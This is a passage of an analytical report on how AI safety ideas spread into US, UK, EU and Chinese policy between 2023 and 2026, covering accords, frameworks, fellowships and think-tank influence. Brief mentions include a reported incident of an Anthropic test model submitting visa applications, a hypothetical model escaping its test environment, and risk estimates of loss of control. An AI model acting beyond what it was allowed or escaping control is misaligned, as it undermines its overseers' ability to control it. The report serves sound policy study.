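Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the pledge's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. Politico confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said Huang and administration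 officials had helped shape the text.

As a drafter, Meta was very unlikely to follow the founding network's direction. It had opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the European Code of Practice. Zuckerberg had surely heard the community's arguments by then, and Meta had its own safety framework, but nobody has reported that a safety organisation contributed to the draft.

### What the accord contains

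The accord is one page long, plus signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. First, a company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) during training and use. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

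METR's 2023 proposal had five components, and the accord treats them very unevenly.

| METR's component | In the accord | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Limits beyond which scaling is unsafe | Absent | None needed |
| Protections | Changed: "robust internal controls", with no stated standard | Controls over financial reporting |
| Evaluation | Kept: companies monitor capabilities and alignment | Security testing, but only for hacking |
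| Response if protections aren't ready | Changed: companies fix the problems they find | Ordinary follow-up to an audit |
| Accountability | Kept in corporate form: an auditor and a board committee | Financial auditing and corporate governance |

Three of the accord's four layers could have come directly from company law. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act made managers of public companies assess their own controls over financial reporting, required outside auditors to check that assessment at larger companies, and put independent directors in charge of hiring those auditors. Many companies also have internal auditors who report to the same directors. Zuckerberg and Huang run public companies, so they deal with this system every year.

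The AI safety community had proposed similar measures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) cites work by Jonas Schuett, a co-author of the GovAI summary on frontier AI, who argues that developers need internal auditors to check that they keep their own safety commitments. But the community took this idea from corporate governance, where internal auditing is common, so its appearance in the accord is almost no evidence of the network's influence.

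The instruction to monitor alignment during training, by contrast, would not have come from accounting, and hardly anyone outside the AI safety community used that language before 2022. So some of the community's thinking reached the White House, probably through the companies, whose staff use the word "alignment" every day.

The accord contains no if-then commitment, so no test result would oblige a company to delay a release. If an auditor found shortly before a launch that the new model could escape from its test environment, the board committee would have to see that the company dealt with the problem, but the company could launch the model first without breaching the accord.

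### The December deadlines

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", had no dates or penalties. On 15 October the task force that oversees it, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting and adopted a charter. This began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the group commissioned a study of AI risk in three areas: hacking, including attacks on essential infrastructure; biological and other dual-use dangers; and "model control and accountability". The last is a fairly direct description of what the AI safety community worries about.

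Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads the task force with three vice chairs from elsewhere in government. None of the four made a career in AI safety. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. One of the vice chairs, Emil Michael, will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. Participants in the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

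On 3 December the White House announced what the six companies had agreed to do, and by when:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

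Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside has examined a model. The companies also choose their own auditors.

Even so, the promise of an outside auditor goes further than California's law, from which legislators had removed compulsory audits a year earlier. Oddly, a voluntary accord written by Meta's chief executive includes something that industry groups had helped keep out of a statute. This is probably because a company risks much less by hiring an auditor under a pledge it can drop. The accord may also have helped the companies by making a law seem less urgent. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the accord a stopgap while Congress remains stuck,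 although the text acknowledges that turning the steps into law over time may make sense.

The White House was politically independent of the founding network, but the companies that supplied the text were only partly independent of it. Evaluation survived in substance and "frontier" mainly as a word, but the responsible scaling policy, meaning a promise about what happens at a threshold, did not survive.

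### China's own rules

The dinner where Zuckerberg talked to Johnson was for Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed during the visit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. China had come to the subject in a different way.

China's first general rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023, a month before Anthropic published the first RSP. A company whose service could influence public opinion had to register its model and pass a security assessment before release. This is closer to licensing than anything in the American laws, and China didn't need the AI safety community to think of testing models in advance. But the tests covered different risks. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company must show, among other things, that its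 model upholds "core socialist values" and avoids discrimination. A national standard of April 2025 covers 31 kinds of risk, including content, discrimination and reliability, but still leaves out catastrophic risks.

Catastrophic risk entered Chinese policy later, mostly through non-binding documents. In September 2024 TC260, a committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published an AI safety framework that covered weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. An update a year later made "prevent loss of control" a principle. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as something to monitor. Two months later Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

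Chinese officials could have reached this position on their own, because the country has had a national system for emergency planning since the early 2000s and tends to fit new dangers into it. But they also had contact with the Western debate. In September 2024 a group of Chinese and foreign scientists called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, signed the statement, which came out of a series of meetings whose conveners include Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. If Xue carried the idea into government, he did so through ordinary persuasion, as an eminent Chinese scholar whom no Western donor had put in the post.

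### The Shanghai framework and its authors

The Chinese document that most resembles a Western frontier safety framework appeared in July 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The document sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. When a model approaches a yellow line, the developer should add protections and oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread.

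The framework borrows extensively from its Western counterparts. Like them, it covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control, and it keeps METR's link between a test result and a response. For biology, it recommends two Western tests, including WMDP, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety helped create. As written, the framework preserves more of the original idea than the White House accord does.

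Concordia is not an independent adopter, however, because its founder, Brian Tse, had been a policy affiliate of GovAI when it was still part of Oxford University. Judged by ties to the founding network before 2022, Concordia's leadership is inside the network or very near its edge. The Shanghai laboratory is more independent, and its decision to put its name to the framework is some evidence that the ideas appealed to Chinese scientists. But the framework is a model for other developers, and they have been slow to adopt it.

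Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were among the twenty that eventually signed the Seoul commitments. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three had published the safety framework it promised. Five of the other seventeen hadn't either. If nationality made no difference, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among the eight defaulters is

(8 ÷ 20) × (7 ÷ 19) × (6 ÷ 18) ≈ 0.05

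or about 5%. So the pattern is probably not luck, though these companies were also younger and smaller than Google or Microsoft, and that may matter more than where they are based.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to do red-teaming and "alignment checks". The passages quoted from the commitments don't mention a threshold or a pause. Concordia later found that only three of the thirteen Chinese developers it surveyed had published the results of any risk evaluation. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but kept the results private.

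A government-affiliated institute went a little further in November 2025, when it reported on tests of fifteen Chinese models that write code and rated two of them as high risk. One concern was how often untrained people could produce a complete cyberattack with a model's help, which is very close to the Western idea of uplift. The report also refers to risk frameworks from the EU, Britain and the major AI developers.

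Zhang and colleagues see this as part of an "emerging global convergence". They want Chinese regulators to make such frameworks compulsory, and one of them was also a fellow of a British AI safety programme, so they have a motive to be optimistic. The lists of dangers have converged, but listing dangers takes little effort, and another study they cite found that Chinese labs acknowledge dangerous-capability tests without having adopted them systematically. In early 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments before central regulators restricted its use in state enterprises and agencies. They did so because of data security concerns, not because it had crossed a capability threshold.

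The Chinese state was therefore more independent of the founding network than the White House was, and it adopted fewer of the network's ideas. Official policy now uses the community's vocabulary and reflects some of its fears. The substance of the community's ideas appears mostly in the Shanghai framework, which someone close to the network helped to write.

### Were these ideas already standard practice?

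One could object that neither case tests much, because by 2025 the ideas were already standard practice in the industry. All six companies that signed the accord had already published safety frameworks. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, also found that they had already adopted several of its practices. If Zuckerberg wrote down what his peers were doing, and they were doing it because of METR and Anthropic, then the accord reflects influence from 2023 and is no evidence of whether outsiders found the ideas convincing in 2026.

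This seems right about the promise to monitor models and much of CAISI's testing, but it is less convincing for the June order. The administration had spent a year removing safety policies and then, after Mythos, added a capability threshold that Biden's order hadn't contained. Without the existing tests, the government might have needed another year to work out what to measure. But officials had reopened the question, and they did not want to flatter the people who first raised it.

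The ideas did not spread to China through standard practice either, since most companies there that had signed the same commitments as Google and OpenAI had no public framework. If the accord's drafters had merely copied standard practice, they would also have copied the thresholds, which were the central feature of most of the frameworks that signatories of the commitments had published.

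## The argument that the founding network still controls the agenda

People who think the founding network runs AI policy seldom mention Beijing or Mark Zuckerberg's accord. They mention jobs and grants in London and Washington. Some put it crudely. "The weirdos have captured Westminster" is a line from Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), which attributes their rise to Silicon Valley money. A more careful critic could turn the complaint into an argument with five premises:

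1. The ideas began in the network.
2. Its members or grantees held the posts where adopters chose among options.
3. Without them, adopters would have chosen differently.
4. Rival concerns, such as discrimination, jobs and market power, did not get a comparable hearing.
5. The same people still decide how the ideas are revised.

Critics have mostly documented the network's positions and grants and assumed that these give it control of the agenda. That assumption needs evidence, because a person can hold a senior position for years without changing any decisions.

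The claim about origins is largely true. Members of the network designed RSPs, made self-replication a capability to test for, and worked with OpenAI staff to define frontier AI by its dangers. The claim is weaker for tests for hacking and biological weapons risks, whose methods are older than the network.

### Careers in companies and governments

Holden Karnofsky went from funding the field to drafting a company's policy. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and he sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021. He was later a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he wrote about voluntary commitments such as RSPs, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and his former roommate, Dario Amodei, is chief executive. The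 company confirmed to Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, that he was working on its responsible scaling policy. Karnofsky's influence was direct, since he helped to design the idea of RSPs and then led Anthropic's rewrite of its own.

Paul Christiano has held more posts, but what he did in them is less clear. In autumn 2023 he advised the British Taskforce on frontier AI and was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. So he was advising a government that tested AI companies while helping to oversee one of them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records that he left the Trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

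The US institute also hired from outside the network. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names four other appointees from the same day. They include Rob Reich, a Stanford philosopher who had written a book criticising the power of big philanthropy, and Mark Latonero, who had worked on technology and human rights.

Markus Anderljung of GovAI spent much of 2022 on secondment to the Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. He advised on how Britain should regulate AI. Yet the plan that ministers published in March 2023 left AI mostly to existing regulators, who would deal with it according to how people used it. In a paper four months later, Anderljung argued that such rules were not enough for the most capable models. If he made that case inside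 the Cabinet Office, ministers did not adopt it.

Jade Leung probably did more than anyone else in the network to shape what a government tests. She helped found GovAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, and worked on governance at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023. She then joined the British Taskforce and became chief technology officer of the institute that grew out of it. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, as Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) reported. The British government credits her with a leading role in establishing the institute and building its research.

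But her arrival came too late to explain the most important British choice, the scope of the Bletchley summit. Officials had published the scope a month before the UK government announced her recruitment at the end of October 2023. The same announcement named Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in testing AI models for social harms.

The European Code of Practice is easier to judge because its drafters are named. Nine independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups, wrote its chapter on safety and security. Anderljung, a vice-chair, is the clearest member of the founding network among them. Yoshua Bengio, who came to share the network's fears too late to count as a founder, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Matthias Samwald, who studies AI in medicine, chaired the group on risk assessment. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament best known for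 warning about the power of technology companies, chaired the group on companies' internal governance.

These experts drafted the text themselves, which most advisers never do. But they were working out the details of duties that the AI Act had already created, and they had to take comments from companies, governments and campaigners on several drafts. The network was represented in the drafting and got a sympathetic hearing, but it was far from having sole control of the text.

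### Horizon's fellows

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of the network's access to the American government, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in policy jobs. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022.

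The fellows were well placed. The three senators Chuck Schumer relied on for AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that lawmakers who concentrated on extinction would neglect harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and weaker privacy. She also argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to meet its conditions. Two of the likely winners had ties to Open Philanthropy, which had made the grant to OpenAI and whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

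Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the organisation had taken no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. He added that it funded many people who did not share its worries about catastrophe, and that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, or direct fellows to particular offices.

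Horizon's denial slightly oversimplifies. Bordelon found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. But Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview, so the document doesn't show that fellows had to share its views. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said the committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips.

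Horizon did not invent the practice of paying for staff in government. Other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for fellows in Congress. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid for staff in the White House science office. These examples don't answer Stretton's objection, but they make Horizon's fellowships weaker evidence of a plan peculiar to this network.

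The programme kept growing. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and received $11.8 million in 2023 from another foundation run by Moskovitz and his wife.

Despite this access, Congress has enacted none of the four ideas, and Blumenthal's licensing plan did not become law. The frontier AI laws came from California, New York and Illinois, whereas Horizon was placing its fellows in Washington. Fellows may have had more effect on chip export controls on China, which two of Horizon's profiles mention, but that policy has other supporters and is not one of the four ideas. The network's access in Washington is therefore better documented than its access elsewhere, but it produced less of what critics say the network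 wanted.

### RAND and the executive order

In December 2023, a second Politico investigation described researchers at the defence think tank RAND as key influences behind the requirements that Biden's executive order placed on AI companies, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

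RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, links many of the organisations in this story. He founded CSET, the Georgetown research centre, with money from Open Philanthropy, and then worked in Biden's White House. He joined Anthropic's Trust in September 2023 and left that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses documents the newspaper obtained to show that Matheny, while at the White House, hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. The newspaper concedes that ties to a think tank do not mean its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

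One piece of evidence concerns influence on policy, not just ties. At an internal RAND meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week. He may have exaggerated, since heads of think tanks like to tell their staff that the work matters, but he was in a position to know and was describing influence on a particular document days before it appeared.

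Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher, disputed part of the story, telling VentureBeat that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or known about it. He pointed out that the order's provisions on protecting model weights were already in the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House months earlier. He acknowledged that RAND's work might have indirectly influenced other parts. He also found the suspicion odd, because RAND exists to give research to policymakers.

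Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Biden signed the order that month, so this gift can hardly have paid for the research behind it. Yet The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* states as fact that RAND "heavily shaped" the order, then immediately gives a total of $25 million in grants, which apparently includes the October gift.

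RAND's Jeff Alstott tried more directly to supply a text. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said this was because the proposal was not final. The secrecy is a fair reason for suspicion, but the proposal failed. Neither Biden's order nor any later American law on frontier AI requires a licence. Alstott's public testimony to a Senate panel that September was better received. Mitt Romney, a Republican with no known ties to the founding network, said it had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

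The table separates what people have shown about access from what they have shown about words on a page.

| Person or body | Documented tie | Documented influence on a text |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, then Anthropic | Helped to design RSPs and led Anthropic's rewrite |
| Christiano | British advisory board, US institute, Anthropic's Trust | Anthropic's first policy credits his framework; no government text does |
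| Anderljung | Cabinet Office in 2022, vice-chair for the EU Code | British officials briefly used his definition; he helped to draft the Code |
| Leung | GovAI and OpenAI, then the British institute | Co-wrote two founding papers and helped to set the institute's research |
| Horizon fellows | Posts in Congress and federal agencies | None shown for the four ideas |
| RAND | Grants of about $26 million in 2023 | Matheny's remark about the order |

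Network members clearly held decision-making posts, but the evidence in the right-hand column is much stronger for Anthropic's policy and the European Code than for anything that happened in Washington.

### Would Britain have chosen differently?

Between April and September 2023, the British taskforce went from promoting AI to evaluating its dangers. The founding network's influence could explain this change, but so could several other factors.

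In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Anderljung said that policy had gone better over the previous six months than he had expected. He attributed this mainly to ChatGPT's release and its consequences, although he had good reason to credit his own field. He gave some credit to the growing number of people who worked on AI governance.

ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation. Five months after its release, the government set up a taskforce to promote AI adoption. The warnings came afterwards. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and began to speak about AI's dangers, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. At the end of the month hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the summit in June. ITPro Today's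 *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers at that time as "in a state of panic". The law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, writing on Inforrm, thought claims of an existential threat had jolted a supposedly pro-technology prime minister into action.

The network helped produce those warnings. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and Open Philanthropy had given the center $5.2 million in late 2022. But a one-sentence statement from a small San Francisco nonprofit would not have alarmed Downing Street without the signatures of Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading companies. Hinton and Bengio were outsiders who had changed their minds, while the executives were partly insiders and also had commercial interests.

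Sunak had an aim of his own, which was to make Britain the home of international AI safety regulation. The EU was already writing the main law on everyday uses of AI, so a British summit on those would have added little, but no one yet led on frontier risk. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that by October he was personally pressing other countries to declare AI capable of "catastrophic harm".

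Without the network, Britain would probably still have had a taskforce, because it had already funded one, and perhaps a summit. The taskforce would have tested models for hacking and biological weapons, but probably not for self-replication so soon. It might also have spent more of its first year on fraud or misinformation, and kept "foundation model" in its name. The network therefore seems to have changed the emphasis and some of the content of British policy, but probably not the decision to act.

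### Were present harms crowded out?

The Bletchley summit best supports the critics' argument because its scope mostly excluded bias and job losses, but other agendas from the same period look different.

Schumer held nine forums on AI in the autumn of 2023. Raji attended the opening forum, where two Horizon fellows were also present. Separate sessions covered workers, elections, privacy and liability, copyright, and high-impact uses such as finance and health. Only one of the nine was about safeguarding against catastrophe, so if Horizon was meant to focus the Senate's agenda on extinction, it had little success.

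Biden's executive order was similarly broad. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to jobs among its subjects. A year earlier, the White House had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which was almost entirely about present harms. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote it, later became one of the main critics of the network in Politico. People with rival concerns had therefore also held White House posts and written White House documents.

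Rival concerns have also become law. New York City began enforcing mandatory bias audits of automated hiring tools in July 2023. Illinois has both a frontier AI law and a law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment. Most of the EU's AI Act covers particular uses, such as hiring, credit and policing. Its duties for the most capable models were a late addition.

The British institute's tests in its first year also covered effects on society, as Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, report. 

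The critics have stronger evidence in the European Code. Its first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination, one of their main concerns, among the systemic risks. The final version leaves it out of the four risks that companies must always examine, although they still have to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for others. Companies also wanted lighter duties, so the change doesn't show whose influence was decisive.

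Market power has probably received the least attention of all. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2025) argues that Britain's Labour government risks reinforcing technology monopolies in its effort to make the country an "AI superpower". In its account, the hope of economic growth pushed competition aside, so fear of extinction is not the obvious reason for the neglect.

Venkatasubramanian worried that Congress gives technology so little attention that it would get only "one shot" at AI, and that catastrophic risk would use it up. RAND's spokesperson answered that analysts can discuss both kinds of risk at once. Analysts can, but a congressional committee with little time may not be able to. Congress has passed no general law on AI discrimination and no law on frontier models, so if it did spend its attention on catastrophic risk, no law on frontier models resulted.

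Raji's complaint about resources is better supported. Civil rights groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill in September 2023, but Raji thought the network had far more money and was "much more coordinated". So rival concerns did get a hearing in most places, but there were fewer people to follow up on them.

### Who revises the ideas now

Members of the network still move into important jobs. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and the committee that oversees safety in September 2026. The network also still revises company policies, with Karnofsky in charge of the 2026 rewrite.

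The founding network no longer agrees on how to revise the frameworks. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. In November he argued that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Nine months earlier, Karnofsky's rewrite of Anthropic's framework had removed the company's general promise to pause. On the day Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's board, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic over the risk of extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

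A community can control an agenda even when its members disagree, if they make up every side of the debate. This is largely true of the debate about Anthropic's policy, in which Karnofsky, Habryka and most of the other prominent voices came from the same community. But the people with formal power over Anthropic are changing. Four of the Trust's five original members have left, and their successors include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Ben Bernanke, who once ran the Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped to lead California's expert report. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy official held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. When Vas Narasimhan joined, Anthropic listed seven board members, none of them from Open Philanthropy, and the Trust had appointed most of them.

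Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, so the network did pick some of these outsiders, directly or through people it had chosen. That gives it some influence over later appointments. But a former central banker has no obligation to agree with the network about capability thresholds, and each round of appointments weakens the network's connection to the trustees.

In Britain, Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She remains vice-chair of the institute and an adviser on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's directors are now Henry de Zoete, a former Downing Street adviser, and Nate Burnikell. An earlier interim director came from GCHQ. The network still has influence at the institute, but now shares it with many others.

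In Washington, people outside the network have been making the revisions. The June order gave the National Security Agency responsibility for the hacking threshold, and Zuckerberg drafted the September accord. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg and David Sacks had also played a key role in lobbying Trump against signing the order in May. By keeping the order from being signed for a few weeks, the network's opponents exercised the kind of agenda control that Bachrach and Baratz described.

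### What the premises support

The argument is strongest for Anthropic, where members of the network wrote, advised on and rewrote the policy. This is not very surprising, since people from the same circles founded the company.

For governments, the argument is mostly right about where the ideas came from and who held the posts. Without the network, officials would have chosen differently on particular items, such as self-replication tests, and on the emphasis of British policy in 2023. Rivals went unheard at Bletchley and partly unheard on the European Code, but they were heard in the Senate forums and on Biden's order. The same people no longer decide policy in Washington, and it is increasingly doubtful that they still do in London.

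These findings support the claim that in 2023 the network supplied many of the options that governments considered, and sometimes the people who explained them. Unpublished drafts of Biden's order or the summit papers could still suggest that the network had more influence then, but they could not show that it controls what governments decide now, because people outside the network wrote the American texts of 2026.

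## The arguments from merit and from self-interest

People outside the founding network may have taken up its ideas because the ideas were good. On this view, they examined the reasons for them and adopted them freely, later evidence supported the ideas, and the adopters improved them. The more cynical view is that companies and governments took whatever was easy to adopt, flattering or useful against competitors. Some of the facts fit both views, since an idea can be both good and convenient.

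### Opponents who came round

The best evidence for the argument from merit comes from people who had opposed the network's proposals. Fei-Fei Li spoke out against SB 1047, and within a year she had co-led the expert group that Governor Newsom set up after his veto. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), endorsed outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* slightly overstates the overlap when it describes the recommendations as mostly mirroring the policies Newsom had just vetoed, apart from legal liability. None of the report's eight principles calls for a ban on risky releases or a way to shut a model down.

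Deborah Raji, who had told Politico that a focus on extinction would crowd out attention to present harms, was in the report's writing and editing group. Members contributed in different ways, so she didn't necessarily agree with every line. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who later advised the Trump White House, was lukewarm about its successor, SB 53. He told Transformer that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would hardly make the average American trust AI companies, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

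*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release about SB 53 from Senator Scott Wiener's office, collects more favorable statements. Darius Emrani, a former autonomous vehicle engineer, said that transparency had made self-driving cars safer. Steve Newman, who co-founded the startup whose product became Google Docs, wanted information about AI's risks. But Wiener's office chose whom to quote, and some of those people had ties to the AI safety community. Stuart Russell is one of its founding academics, and Andreas Stuhlmüller's company, Elicit, grew out of a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded.

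Some academics reject the community's whole outlook but still want some of the same measures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that drastic interventions against superintelligent AI would make things much worse. Yet they call reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal. Incident reports and published test results serve that goal whether or not superintelligence is coming. A compulsory pause looks much more like the interventions they oppose.

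*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,550 papers from AI ethics and AI safety and found a similar overlap. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, and the safety papers with risks from future capabilities. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. This probably helps explain why disclosure spread further than anything else in the 2023 proposals, since people could want it for quite different reasons.

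The outsiders' support is therefore narrower than the argument from merit requires. They strongly support testing models and publishing the results, but their support is much weaker for thresholds that stop a company's work, which were the point of RSPs.

One of these outsiders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also led the California group, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust seven months after the report came out. Anthropic has since appointed him its first chief global affairs officer. These roles could have influenced his earlier opinion only if he expected them, and nobody has shown that he did. Still, they make his opinion less useful as evidence than Li's.

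### Whether they could have refused

Newsom's veto shows that he could refuse. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked three academics to provide such a trajectory analysis.

The group released a draft in March 2025, named 24 reviewers, and collected further comments before publishing the final version in June. At least three of the reviewers, Markus Anderljung, Helen Toner and Miles Brundage, had worked in the network's organisations before 2022. The others included Narayanan, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Janet Napolitano, a former homeland security secretary. California was therefore much better placed than a ministry that hears from a single institute.

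The group's reasons also don't depend on believing in runaway AI. Bommasani and colleagues argued that policymakers should count modelling, simulations and historical cases as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. They cited the early internet, where design choices proved hard to undo. They conceded that experts disagree about how likely the severe risks are, and that there is still no rigorous science of AI evaluation.

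By June, the group thought the evidence that models could help novices with weapons had grown since its March draft. It cited the companies' own reports of "concerning capability jumps", which rest on dangerous-capability evaluations. The outsiders had therefore judged for themselves, but partly from data that companies produced with methods the network had helped to design. This is normal for anyone who relies on specialists, but it makes outside checks more important. Legislators removed compulsory audits from SB 53 before passing it.

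### Copying under uncertainty

Most adopters did nothing as thorough as this, and copying a respected peer can look just like agreement.

Suppose that each of twelve companies can tell a good safety framework from a useless one 70% of the time. All twelve adopt it. If they judged independently, someone who started at even odds should now be almost certain that the framework is good:

(0.7 ÷ 0.3)¹² ≈ 26,000 to 1

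If only two companies judged it and the other ten copied them, the odds are

(0.7 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 5.4 to 1

The ten copiers would be acting reasonably, because even a company whose own staff thought the framework useless would have two opinions against that one. So sensible companies can all adopt something on very little evidence.

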